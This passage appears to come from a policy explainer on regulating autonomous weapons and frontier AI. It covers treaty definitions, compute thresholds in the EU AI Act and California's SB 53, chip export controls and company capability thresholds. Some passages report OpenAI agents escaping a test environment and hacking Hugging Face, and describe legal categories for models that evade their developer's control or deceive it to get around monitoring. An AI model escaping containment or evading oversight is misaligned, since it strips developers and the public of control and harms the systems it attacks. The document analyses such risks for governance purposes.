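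Two further sentences settle most of the difficult cases. Under the first, the description still covers a system if a human has decided which kinds of target it may attack. The second excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The description therefore covers a weapon ordered to attack any hostile radar in an area, but not one ordered to attack a single radar that an officer has picked.

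Delegations disagreed over the word "group". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, records Pakistan's objection that commanders usually define groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks" were a specific group, the second sentence would cancel the first. The ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets". In den Bosch kept his own wording, but the United Nations transcript for 4 September records his explanation that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the machine chooses. This definition would include "that column of tanks" but not "any tanks in the valley".

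Pakistan also reminded delegates that the description does not prohibit or permit anything, and that later paragraphs set out the legal consequences. A closing clause lets states add or exclude types of system in future. Both features made the description easier to accept, just as states have found it easy to keep the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction.

### Capability or design

Several states wanted to define the weapons by purpose. Israel proposed replacing "can" with "designed to", because weapons treaties usually refer to design, which reflects a weapon's intended use. India agreed, and China wanted the text to cover only systems designed to kill people. In den Bosch was reluctant, saying that the phrase came from a protocol he did not consider one of the convention's best. India replied that the disputes over Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, arose from a different phrase,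 "primarily designed to".

Norway answered that design intent is "a very fickle thing to prove", since makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes. Switzerland warned that the change would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it is for. By 4 September the draft used "is capable of". According to that day's United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded that neither the designers' purpose nor a system's main function decides whether the description covers it, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind but had not adopted them. An understanding read into the record is weaker than treaty text, but it would make it hard for a government to defend an autonomous weapon the way governments defend white phosphorus smoke shells.

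The United States, Russia, India and Israel also wanted the main sentence to mention lethality. Russia suggested adding "causing death to a person". Norway objected that nobody could then classify a weapon before firing it and seeing the result. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) had instead covered a system even when its users only injure people or destroy objects.

### Why the description omits machine learning

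The description names no technology. France wanted it to be broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve, Sweden praised the same neutrality, and Chile stressed that it was not limited to systems that include AI. One reason is that autonomy does not depend on AI. As UNODA's *What are LAWS?* explains, it can come from a fixed sequence of actions or from software that derives its behaviour from data. A definition based on machine learning would exclude a weapon that chooses its own target by comparing radar signals with a stored list, and would include software that only helps a person look at pictures.

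India also feared that even the existing reference to "technological components" could hamper peaceful research, because the components of an autonomous weapon have more civilian than military uses. Naming machine learning would have increased that risk.

The December 2025 draft mentions machine learning in a rule about how systems operate. States should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The rule covers such changes whatever software causes them.

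### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a targeting aid

A close-in weapon system is a ship's last defence against missiles, and typically combines a radar, a computer and a fast-firing gun. The crew may have only seconds to react to a missile, so they can switch the system to an automatic mode in which it detects an incoming object, determines from its speed and course whether it is a threat, and fires if it is. The crew have chosen the characteristics of a threat but not the particular missile, so the system fits the description even if a sailor is watching and can stop the firing.

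If the crew aim the same gun at an aircraft they have chosen themselves, the exclusion for specific targets seems to apply, although the gun can still choose its own. The classification therefore depends partly on the equipment and partly on how the crew use it in each attack, and an inspector who examined the ship in port could assess only the equipment. Some delegations wanted to exclude these defences from the description. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control and the resulting rules would hardly affect them.

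The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to an area and circles until it finds a target. Its operators do not need to know where any target is. It compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People built the library and decided how close a match must be, but the munition selects the individual radar, so it also fits the description.

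A similar munition sent against one vehicle that an officer has chosen would fall outside the definition, even if it searched for that vehicle all day. Brazil objected to this. A conventional fire-and-forget missile reaches its target before much can change, whereas a munition that loiters for hours or days may strike after civilians have arrived. Brazil proposed that personnel should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" before the exclusion applied, and Switzerland supported it. Norway was interested in the proposal but accepted that a compromise would leave out some systems of concern.

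Suppose instead that an AI targeting aid scans drone video, marks a truck as a probable rocket launcher and reports 90% confidence. An officer looks at the images and approves the strike, and an aircraft bombs the truck. The software and the aircraft are outside the description because a human determined the specific target. The ICRC also excludes such decision aids from its definition, and France said the general law of war covers cases in which a human does the targeting.

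This boundary is only as reliable as the officer's judgement. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour has 18 seconds for each, but still formally determines every one. The description sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't specify what the officer must know. Cuba complained that choosing a target during planning does not guarantee meaningful human control. The December draft called for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but only for weapons that fit the description. The description therefore excludes the system most dependent on AI, but appears to cover a landmine with a mechanical fuze.

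### Unpredictable weapons

Most states that want a treaty favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Brazil endorsed this approach on 31 August on behalf of 39 states. They still have to decide what to ban. The main proposals would probably all leave the ship's gun and the Harpy lawful in normal military use.

The December draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The ICRC wants a broader ban, on systems whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its main example is a weapon whose behaviour changes through machine learning after activation. Functioning and effects need separate attention because a landmine works as its maker expects, but nobody knows who will step on it. The draft rule also depends on circumstances.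 It could allow a Harpy munition to search an empty stretch of sea for an hour but might not allow it to search a crowded coast for a day.

Sari disputes the ICRC's view that a commander must be satisfied, when activating a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. The law requires an attacker to verify the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not tell a commander whether an object a sensor has just found is a launcher or a civilian vehicle, and with a Harpy nobody can check until after launch. If only humans may make such checks, Sari argues, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not believe. He would let the machine do part of the verification, provided that its operator can anticipate how it will do so and account for the result. This is a good objection to the ICRC's reasoning, but it does not undermine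 the ban on unpredictable weapons, because Sari's own solution also depends on predictability.

It is harder to agree on how predictable a system must be. Türkiye wanted the text to require systems to be "adequately" predictable and reliable, and protested when a draft removed the adverb. The adverb lets each government decide what is adequate, while a strict reader of the text without it could argue that any system that sometimes fails does not meet the requirement.

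### Weapons that target people

The ICRC's other proposed ban covers weapons that attack people directly. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting the development or use of systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The first criterion borrows from the mine ban. The ban covers systems "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by arguing that the maker intended a different use.

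The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and a machine may not detect this. Police forces and armed groups might also acquire the weapons. Sri Lanka, the Holy See and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots backed a ban, but the draft report of July 2026 did not include one. Norway noted that many states wanted an outright ban but that there were other ways to deal with such weapons. Russia sees no need for any new prohibitions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm in war.

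A ban defined by target also leaves a large gap. A munition programmed to find military trucks does not have people in its target profile, but it will kill the drivers. If it recognises targets with a camera and software, an update might be enough to switch the profile from trucks to soldiers, and an inspector could not see the change from the outside. The ICRC's words "or used" would make the resulting attack unlawful but could not prevent the update.

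For autonomous weapons that remain lawful, the ICRC wants to limit targets to things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time the weapon strikes. This limit appeared in earlier drafts but not in the July draft.

### Weapons that cannot be used lawfully

The least controversial ban covers autonomous weapons that no one could use in compliance with the law of war, including those that are inherently indiscriminate. The December draft would also have states refrain from making, buying, storing or transferring them, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban systems that both work without human control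 or oversight and cannot comply with the law.

A ban on using unlawful weapons adds little, because using them is already unlawful. The ICRC asked for its extra provisions so that the text would "not merely restate" existing law. Türkiye supported the text only on the condition that it did no more than that, and put on record that the paragraphs worded as obligations only reflect duties each state already has. The test also leaves every government to judge its own weapons, which was the weakness of Captain Crozier's "useless cruelty" proposal in 1899. The restriction on making and storing such weapons is more useful, though it depends on the same judgement.

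### Weapons that learn

China has come closest to defining the prohibited class by an AI method. *China's position on autonomous weapons* describes a definition in which a device must meet all of several conditions. These include indiscriminate effect, meaning the device kills regardless of conditions or targets, and "evolution", meaning it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

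Critics say that this definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation. Few armies would want a weapon that attacks indiscriminately and develops in ways they cannot foresee, so supporters of the ban would give up almost nothing. Chinese delegates told interviewers that the definition was not narrow, because rapid progress, especially in the United States, could soon produce weapons with no human oversight. Even if the delegates are right about the technology, the definition would still exclude a Harpy that never learns, including a copy programmed to target people.

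### The decision of November 2026

The experts' report disappointed some of the states that accepted it. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria told a meeting the following week that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

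Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The states put off deciding whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. Because the working description is provisional, they can also reopen the question of which weapons it covers.

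Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The conference works by consensus, so their opposition blocked a treaty mandate.

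The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Blanchard had argued earlier in the year that governments were wrong to see a treaty as the only worthwhile outcome, since a declaration or guidance can also influence behaviour and prepare the way for later law. That is a fair defence of a non-binding text, but such a text would do least to restrain the governments that already consider new rules unnecessary.

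If the United States or Russia still objects in 2028, supporters of a treaty will have to accept something weaker or negotiate elsewhere, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Russia has said that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive.

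## Computing-power limits and harm-based bans in AI law

The experts drafting rules on autonomous weapons described what a weapon does rather than the technology inside it. The first laws on the most capable AI models instead mostly started from the amount of computation used to train a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication or an addition. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California set one at 10^26. Neither law forbids crossing its threshold, but doing so brings duties to test and report. A draft treaty on superintelligence would make such a threshold a cap. The EU's AI Act also bans some uses of AI, and those bans do not mention computation.

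### Why lawmakers count computation

Legislators may worry about what a model might help someone do, but nobody can test its abilities before it exists. The amount of computation used to train it is easier to predict, because developers have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much a training run will take. Models trained with more computation have also tended to perform better, and large runs cost so much that a high legal threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

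The usual estimate multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and six. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

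6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one. A second method uses Meta's report of about 31 million hours of use on H100 chips, each of which can perform almost 10^15 operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, which is typical, they performed 4.4 × 10^25 operations in total. The two estimates differ by about 15%, which matters only for a model close to a threshold.

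### What each threshold triggers

The AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as test results and number of users.

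California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the models it covers by the amount of computation used to train them. As quoted by the California Department of Technology, the law covers any foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The law doesn't let developers rebut this classification or let the state designate models below the threshold. The threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report large training runs. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

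| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 operations |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| Smaller models | The Commission can designate them | Outside the law |
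| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The Legislature |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The European threshold is much easier to change. The Commission can amend it by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, normally within three months. Under the AI Act, the Commission must take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware when it amends the threshold.

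An early version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general power to adjust which developers the law covered. A California Assembly committee analysis records that legislators replaced this power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The National Law Review expects these reports to lead to changes in the law's scope, but the department can only recommend changes, which legislators would have to pass.

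The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. In the United States, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further, though its measures are still proposals. In November its government recommended mandatory safety standards and emergency shutdown powers, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes a new bill that would impose "speed limits" on AI development.

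### How the numbers age

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). This should worry anyone relying on 10^26 as a threshold. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes the training that follows the initial phase. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

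SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, but most of the models Anthropic released in the law's first year seem to have fallen below its computing-power threshold and so needed no report. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, with the law's general duties, if it had trained even one model above the threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it probably covers many of the models that fall below California's.

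In the same LessWrong discussion, Nesov revised his guess that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and said that several of them were probably below 10^26. This weakens a main argument for counting computation, that it is easy to check. The developer can certainly check it, but a well-informed outsider had apparently put some well-known models on the wrong side of California's threshold.

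Better algorithms explain much of the change. In 2024 researchers at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold each year. At the newer rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months, compared with about 27 months at the older rate. The tenfold gap between the California and European thresholds therefore represents no more than about two years of progress.

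These averages may not apply equally to all developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one technique multiplies the efficiency of a 10^20 FLOP training run by only 1.1 but that of a 10^25 FLOP run by four. A threshold may therefore remain effective longer against a small laboratory than against a company that already trains just above it.

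DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how quickly a computing-power threshold can stop tracking what models can do. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the European threshold. Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, took nearly four times the threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat it on most of the standard tests DeepSeek reported.

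Developers also keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for solving problems, which can greatly improve its abilities. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text.

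*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) uses these comparisons to answer a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base voluntary limits partly on how well a model predicts text. The comparisons are weaker evidence against FLOP thresholds, because both laws count the operations spent on reinforcement learning. The scores would be evidence against those thresholds only if reinforcement learning yields more ability per operation than the earlier training, and they don't show whether it does.

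The main gap in limits on training computation is the computation a model uses after training ends. A developer can get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, or by running many copies together, without adding to the training total. Someone can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should count the computation they spend generating such training data, but the definition in SB 53 does not mention it.

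### A first filter

Supporters of computing thresholds usually accept most of this. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using computation as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, and basing decisions about safeguards on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do. On this view, a threshold that catches a safe model does little harm, because the developer only has to run some tests and write a report.

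This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are over-inclusive, but it doesn't help much with the models they miss, because models below the threshold don't get selected for scrutiny. The AI Act partially remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission has to notice the model first. *California SB 53* (2025) has no such remedy, but in it the California Legislature acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and might then need additional legislation.

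The Commission can't solve both problems by changing the threshold. If it raises the threshold to exclude ordinary models as training runs grow, more of the efficient models will fall below it, and lowering it to cover those would burden many firms whose models are nowhere near the frontier. A new threshold works only as long as computation still separates the models the law is meant to cover from the rest.

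### Chips built to fit under the limit

Developers can fall below a training threshold without trying, and American controls on chip exports show that companies also stay under such limits deliberately. The United States had trouble with computing thresholds in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terms used in AI policy, notes that officials had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers became faster. The review calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a legal term stops being a good proxy for the goal behind it.

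In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached or exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Officials included this limit because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

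Nvidia's A100 chip was over the first limit and exactly at the second. Within about a month the company had a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but slower links. It later did the same with its more powerful H100, creating the H800.

| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
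| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing performance, but it was legal because its links to other chips were slower. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. The slower links did make training harder, and DeepSeek's engineers put considerable work into reducing the delays they caused.

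In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on link speed and restricted any chip with a processing performance of 4,800 or more. It also limited performance per square millimetre of silicon, to stop companies from exporting several smaller chips that together did the work of a large one. A second tier of controls began at a processing performance of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a processing performance of 2,368 and a density also just under the relevant limit. The H20 was far slower than the H100 at the arithmetic of training, but it could move data to and from memory faster. The revised rule did not limit memory speed, which is often what matters most when a finished model answers questions.

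Captain Crozier had warned in 1899 that military experts would begin by reading the prohibitions, and Nvidia's engineers evidently did so without breaking any rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it also needed a licence to export the H20, and that summer it agreed to grant licences. A rule of January 2026 went further, replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters must meet conditions that include independent testing. Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H800, fits comfortably within both limits. Officials had to tighten the limits in 2023 because of design changes, but they relaxed the rule in 2026 as a political choice about trade with China.

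### Practices banned for their objective or effect

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI practices outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans apply regardless of model size. They do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so they do not cover weapons.

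The EU AI Act's first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The system must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban applies the same "objective, or the effect" wording to systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

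Suppose a lender's chatbot falsely tells an elderly customer that a loan offer expires in ten minutes. She takes the loan and loses her home. The technique is deceptive, it stopped her from making an informed choice, and the harm is significant. The lender can't avoid the ban by showing that it only wanted to sell loans, because the effect is enough. If the same lie had sold her a ten-euro umbrella, the harm would probably be too small for Article 5, and ordinary consumer law would apply.

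The Commission's original 2021 proposal banned techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour, a test of purpose that would have let the lender argue about its aim. The final wording removes that defence, which the words "primarily designed" leave open for white phosphorus. The word "purposefully" could still cause trouble if a chatbot learns a manipulative technique during training without anyone intending it to. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that the ban can cover such systems, but a court may disagree.

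Other bans in Article 5 require no proof of harm. One forbids using AI to build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras. An inspector needs to know only how the company collected the pictures and what it did with them. Defining the ban this way makes it clear, but leaves out databases of voices. Another ban covers AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. The guidelines limit this ban to systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices. An employer therefore may not use software that reads workers' moods from a webcam but may use software that reads them from emails, even though workers may see little difference between the two.

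More efficient algorithms don't weaken these bans, because the bans apply regardless of how a developer built the model. However, they are harder to amend than the computing-power threshold. The Commission reviews the list of banned practices every year, but adding one takes new legislation by the Parliament and the Council. The threshold can be changed through a quicker procedure, and the chemical convention likewise reserves its slower procedure for core prohibitions.

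### More than fifty people or a billion dollars

California nearly enacted a harm-based ban. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have forbidden a developer to release a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Applying the ban would have required predicting that harm before release, with no past cases to go on. The Red Cross surgeons also had to predict the harm from new weapons, but they could draw on the cases of thousands of patients wounded by older ones. Newsom objected partly because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the ban.

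SB 53 instead uses harm to define the "catastrophic risk" that developers must plan for and report on. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also requires one of three routes to the harm:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
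- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" probably matter more than the exact numbers. If a model helped criminals rob a million people of $2,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but a company could argue that these were a million incidents. The developer also makes the first assessment of its own risk, much as governments judged their own bullets under the Hague declarations. This is less serious in a disclosure law than in a ban, because a developer that underestimates a risk writes a bad plan but doesn't gain permission to do anything.

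The harm threshold failed more visibly in the law's reporting rules. In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. This is consistent with the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

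State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that vetoing the earlier one had been a mistake. The vetoed bill would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under that wording, the state would at least have had to consider the Hugging Face case as a warning. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

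The state's November recommendations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) would require developers to report more kinds of incident and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. Such a cap would regulate an activity, and officials could apply it without waiting for fifty casualties or measuring computing power.

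## Dangerous-capability thresholds for AI models

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a duty or prohibition begins. Most of the thresholds now in use come from AI companies' own safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies helped shape California's SB 53, New York's AI law and the EU AI Act. The thresholds in the companies' policies are meant to specify the dangerous ability itself, which a limit on training computation can only approximate.

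### Help with biological weapons

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds.

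OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need. The September 2025 version sets the weapons threshold at enough help for people with low to medium resources to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind published a revised version in April 2026.

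The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. It describes the risk that a model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to build or more destructive, but leaves each developer to set its own measurable capability levels.

| Document | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|
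| Anthropic, lower threshold | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Filters on dangerous requests, vetting of exempted users, security against theft |
| OpenAI, High | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | No release until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Safeguards and a recommended level of security |
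| European Commission | The company, with outside evaluators and EU supervision | No release unless the company judges the risk acceptable |

OpenAI's fixed baseline of 2021 matters because, if a company compared its new model with everything already available, including rival models, each release would add only a little help and might never cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well hospitals would cope. The same model could therefore cross that threshold in one year and not in another.

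None of the companies specifies how many people a model must be able to help to reach a threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The criticism is fair, since a model that helps one novice in ten thousand poses a very different danger from one that helps nearly everyone who asks.

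Crossing a threshold rarely stops a release. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released the model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5.1, has filters that block dangerous work in biology and other fields, while the version for vetted users, Mythos 5.1, has looser filters. Both use the same underlying model, so the rules triggered by the threshold mostly control who can use the ability it identifies.

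Anthropic went further in its first policy, promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The rewritten policy of February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because a careful company that pauses may leave the lead to careless ones. Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The reasoning is sensible, but it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to skimp on safety.

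### Redefining the automation of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly this year. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, which differ because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

In April Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

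A further revision in July dealt with the possibility that AI tools greatly speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress stayed level, even if it would have been far slower without the tools. Two companies with equally capable AI tools could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one had more chips. This part of the definition measures an effect on the pace of progress. The policy's other test is closer to a test of ability: whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

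Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Frequent revision is probably better than keeping wording known to be ambiguous. But the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can object to a change in its schedules, whereas Anthropic's board can approve a new threshold after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

In May Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it might help. In June Anthropic decided that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than before. It is a problem for a developer to redefine a threshold shortly before deciding whether its own product has reached it, even if the developer acts in good faith.

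### When OpenAI could not rule out a dangerous ability

OpenAI's framework has a higher level, "Critical", which requires safeguards while a model is still in development. In August 2026, tests of a forthcoming model called Astra led OpenAI to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cyberattacks. Without waiting for proof, the company applied its strictest security to work on Astra and required monitoring whenever the model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

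OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It did so partly because of the threshold and partly because OpenAI agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

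This is the best evidence so far that a company threshold can affect development. When its tests were inconclusive, OpenAI assumed there was danger and acted on that assumption, which turned out to be correct. But the company itself ran the tests, interpreted them and decided when to resume work, and it now plans to revise the framework.

Outside evaluators have a growing role in testing models. The EU Code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless the developer can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a plan, announced in November 2026, for four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.

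An earlier review shows why such access matters. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. But METR said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, led it to agree.

### How testers measure ability

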